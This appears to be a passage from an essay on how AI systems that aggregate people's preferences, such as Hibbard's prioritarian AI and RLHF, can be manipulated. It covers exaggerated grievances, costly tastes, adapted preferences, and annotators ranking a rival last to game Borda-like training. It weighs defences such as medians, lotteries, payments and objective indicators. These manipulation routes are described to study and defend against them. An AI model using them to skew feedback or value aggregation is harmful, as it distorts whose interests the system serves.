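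Few people would make themselves miserable to gain influence over an AI, since the misery would usually outweigh the benefit. But a political leader who persuades a million followers that they have been cheated gains extra weight for his cause while they bear the unhappiness.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on people who misstate their preferences. He groups the ways to bias an AI that serves society's combined values by whether they affect who counts as a member of society, how the AI measures each member's values, or how it combines them. Designers can bias the AI by leaving out groups they dislike or asking loaded questions. Outsiders can do so by hacking the system, spreading propaganda, forcing a minority to assimilate or killing people whose values they oppose.

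In one of Baum's scenarios, a country builds a powerful AI that will serve everyone alive at the time. A rival country that spent its money on weapons instead kills the first country's entire population, and the AI goes on to serve the attackers. Hibbard's rating of 0 for the dead does not protect people who are killed before the AI first counts who is alive. Baum also points out that indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and that these values would carry more weight today if genocide had not reduced the number of indigenous people.

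Some ways of changing people's values are good, such as teaching ethics or arguing in public. Baum therefore thinks designers need a standard for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence. They can't derive it from society's combined values, because those values depend on which kinds of influence the designers allow. For Hibbard's AI, they would have to decide whether a leader who stirs up resentment is informing his followers of a real injustice or inventing one.

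#### Costly tastes

A sincere rating can also be low because a person needs more resources than others to be equally satisfied. Ronald Dworkin made this a well-known objection to equalising welfare in *What Is Equality?* (1981), using the example of people who need fine wine to be as content as others are with beer. Suppose an AI divides one unit of resources between two people. The first has ordinary tastes, and her rating equals her share. The second has expensive tastes, and his rating is half his share.

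| Rule | Share for the person with expensive tastes |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0% |
| Square root | 33% |
| Logarithm | 50% |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 4.62$ | 57% |
| $-1/u$ | 59% |
| Leximin | 67% |

If the person with expensive tastes had ordinary ones, he and the other person would each get half the resources under every strictly concave curve. His expensive tastes therefore leave him with less than he would otherwise get under a square root, but under the exponential or a steeper power curve they give him more and leave her with less. He still has no reason to acquire them to get more resources, because his rating would be lower. Under $-1/u$, it would be 0.29 instead of 0.5. The other person has a complaint, because her rating falls from 0.5 to 0.41 when he develops a fondness for fine wine.

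The numbers would be the same if the second person had a disability and needed twice the resources to live equally well. Most people would then want him to get more, and would object to maximizing the plain sum, which would leave him with nothing. But because the numbers are the same, any curve that gives more to the disabled man also gives more to the wine lover.

#### People who have learned to expect little

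Prioritarian weighting also works badly for people who have adapted to hardship. Baum cites Iason Gabriel's discussion of poor people who respond to their poverty by wanting less. They report their feelings sincerely and accurately, but their answers understate how badly their lives are going.

Suppose a woman has lived so long with poverty and discrimination that she rates her situation at 0.6, while an outsider would rate it at 0.2. A reform would raise either figure by 0.1. Under the plain sum, the reform adds 0.1 wherever she starts, so her resignation doesn't matter. With a square-root curve, it adds 0.062 from her own rating but 0.101 from the outsider's, so her gain gets almost two-fifths less weight than it should. If a comfortable man who should be at 0.6 reports 0.2, the AI gives his gain about 1.6 times the weight of an equal gain for her, the reverse of what its designers wanted.

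Adaptation can weaken her influence under the plain sum too, if she has stopped hoping for change and now sees little difference between the available futures. Concave weighting penalises her low expectations a second time. An AI might not correct this error by watching her behaviour, because someone who has given up hope may behave much like someone who is content.

### Possible defences

A median is much harder to manipulate than an average. If five people weight a feature at −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.2. The person at 0.9 can't raise it by claiming 100, and claiming a negative weight would only lower it.

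Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. It estimates each labeler's weights, takes the median for each feature separately, and allows for estimation errors by judging each policy by its worst plausible result. The method would be strategyproof if it estimated everyone's reported weights exactly. Estimation errors let labelers gain slightly from lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each labeler answers more questions. The proof assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently. This assumption often fails when people compete for the same resources, since giving more to one group means giving less to another.

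The method's guarantee of high welfare also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many labelers. It won't be if a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose 80 people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 20 people give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.12, so an AI that maximised the plain sum would side with the 20. The median is −0.1, and adding more people in the same proportions won't change it. Feffer and colleagues note that in their model with two groups, the majority wins every dispute under a median of this kind, even when everyone is honest. Medians stop people from exaggerating by ignoring how strongly anyone feels, but a small group with a lot to lose needs the AI to consider how strongly its members feel.

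Under random dictatorship, the AI picks a person at random and does what that person wants, so nobody has a reason to lie. A minority of 30 per cent gets its way 30 per cent of the time, which is more than it gets from averaging. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can train a single model whose varied answers have the same average effect as holding a lottery for each decision, provided they fix each person's chance of selection before collecting any reports.

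Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that standard RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule of this kind as annotators' answers become free of random error. *MaxMin-RLHF*, which is designed to do more for minorities, has no such protection. RLHF also lacks it if developers train the model to always give the highest-scoring answer instead of varying its answers. An annotator can then help her favourite by ranking its closest rival last, which is a known weakness of the Borda rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) expects annotators to exploit this weakness once they understand how developers combine their judgements. The paper suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, including ones that minimise the largest regret, but Feffer and colleagues warn that a group might be able to game a minimax-regret rule too.

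A random dictatorship ignores how much each person has at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in their four data sets, where preferences did not follow this pattern, but conflicts between a persecuted minority and a majority that is mildly prejudiced against it do. A lottery also suits a chatbot that answers millions of questions much better than it suits Hibbard's AI, which might choose one future for everybody based on one randomly selected person's stated preference.

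Economists often keep people honest by charging them for their influence. If Alice's report changes the AI's choice, she pays an amount equal to what everyone else loses by the change. Exaggerating is then no longer worthwhile, because she would sometimes pay more than the result was worth to her.

Payments can show how much money people would give up for an outcome, but not how badly off they are. If Beth is worse off than Alice by the same amount in every future, and money is worth the same to both, they would make the same payments for the same results, so the argument that ruled out priority without payments still applies. In reality, an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person, who will therefore offer fewer dollars for an equally important benefit. A rule that followed people's offers would tend to favour the rich, the opposite of what Hibbard wanted.

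Payments are also impractical in many systems. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that settling a payment with a phone user for every question would be costly, and proposes adjusting each contributor's weight over time instead. This is safe when the system can score people against a right answer. When values conflict, there may be no right answer, and scoring people by how well they agree with everyone else would reduce minorities' influence because their views are unusual.

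In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept some manipulation and try to limit what people can gain by lying. Their method uses people's choices between pairs of options. For each option, it finds the rival that does best against it and records the share of people who still prefer the option. The share of people who have that option as their favourite can't be larger than this. The AI then chooses each option with a probability proportional to its recorded share. With two options and a population split 60 to 40, it picks them 60 and 40 per cent of the time, whereas standard RLHF can end up always picking the more popular one.

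Suppose half the population ranks three options A, B, C, another 30 per cent ranks them B, A, C, and the remaining 20 per cent ranks them C, B, A. The limits are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so the AI chooses A with 42 per cent probability. If A's supporters all pretend to like B least, B's limit falls to 0.3 and A's chance rises to 50 per cent, the most that any lie could get them.

In general, a group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$. For a group of 1 per cent, this is a weak guarantee, since it allows up to 50.5 per cent. The limit is much tighter when few people outside the group like the option. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. By misreporting, a group could raise its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning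 from human feedback. Under one version of the new method, the average increase was 0.09 points.

The version that most closely followed group sizes was also less popular than RLHF. People preferred its films to a random one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under RLHF. The method considers only people's favourites, so it gives no priority to the worst off. Because it gives every group's favourite some chance, it could also let a small group of haters extract concessions from everyone else, as the lottery in Parliamentarian CEV could.

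Since self-reports can't safely determine who gets priority, a designer who wants to keep prioritarian weighting needs other evidence of how well off people are, such as their health, income, safety and legal freedoms. The AI could ask people what they want and use these indicators to decide how much each person's wishes count. If everyone exaggerated, the result would be a majority vote in which badly off people had extra votes. A small minority would still lose, since ten people with three votes each would have only 30 votes against 90 people with one vote each.

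The AI could protect the minority better by applying the curve to the indicators themselves, using the values it expects them to have in each future. If a future would leave ten people destitute or imprisoned, the AI would weigh that heavily whatever anyone reported. This would also help people who have adapted to hardship, and it would give no extra weight to grievances or expensive tastes. This approach is closer to Rawls's use of primary goods than to Hibbard's use of satisfaction.

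The example of the Colombian officials supports Hibbard's worry that objective measures invite corruption. But his own ratings are no safer from manipulation by people who stand to gain, and outsiders can check an indicator. The transplant lists suggest choosing indicators that nobody can easily change. Blood tests worked better than admission to intensive care, and giving priority to patients on pumps may have increased the number of patients on pumps. Even good indicators will miss some of the people who most need help. A man with severe depression or untreatable pain may have a high income, normal blood tests and full legal rights, so the AI may have only his own account to rely on.
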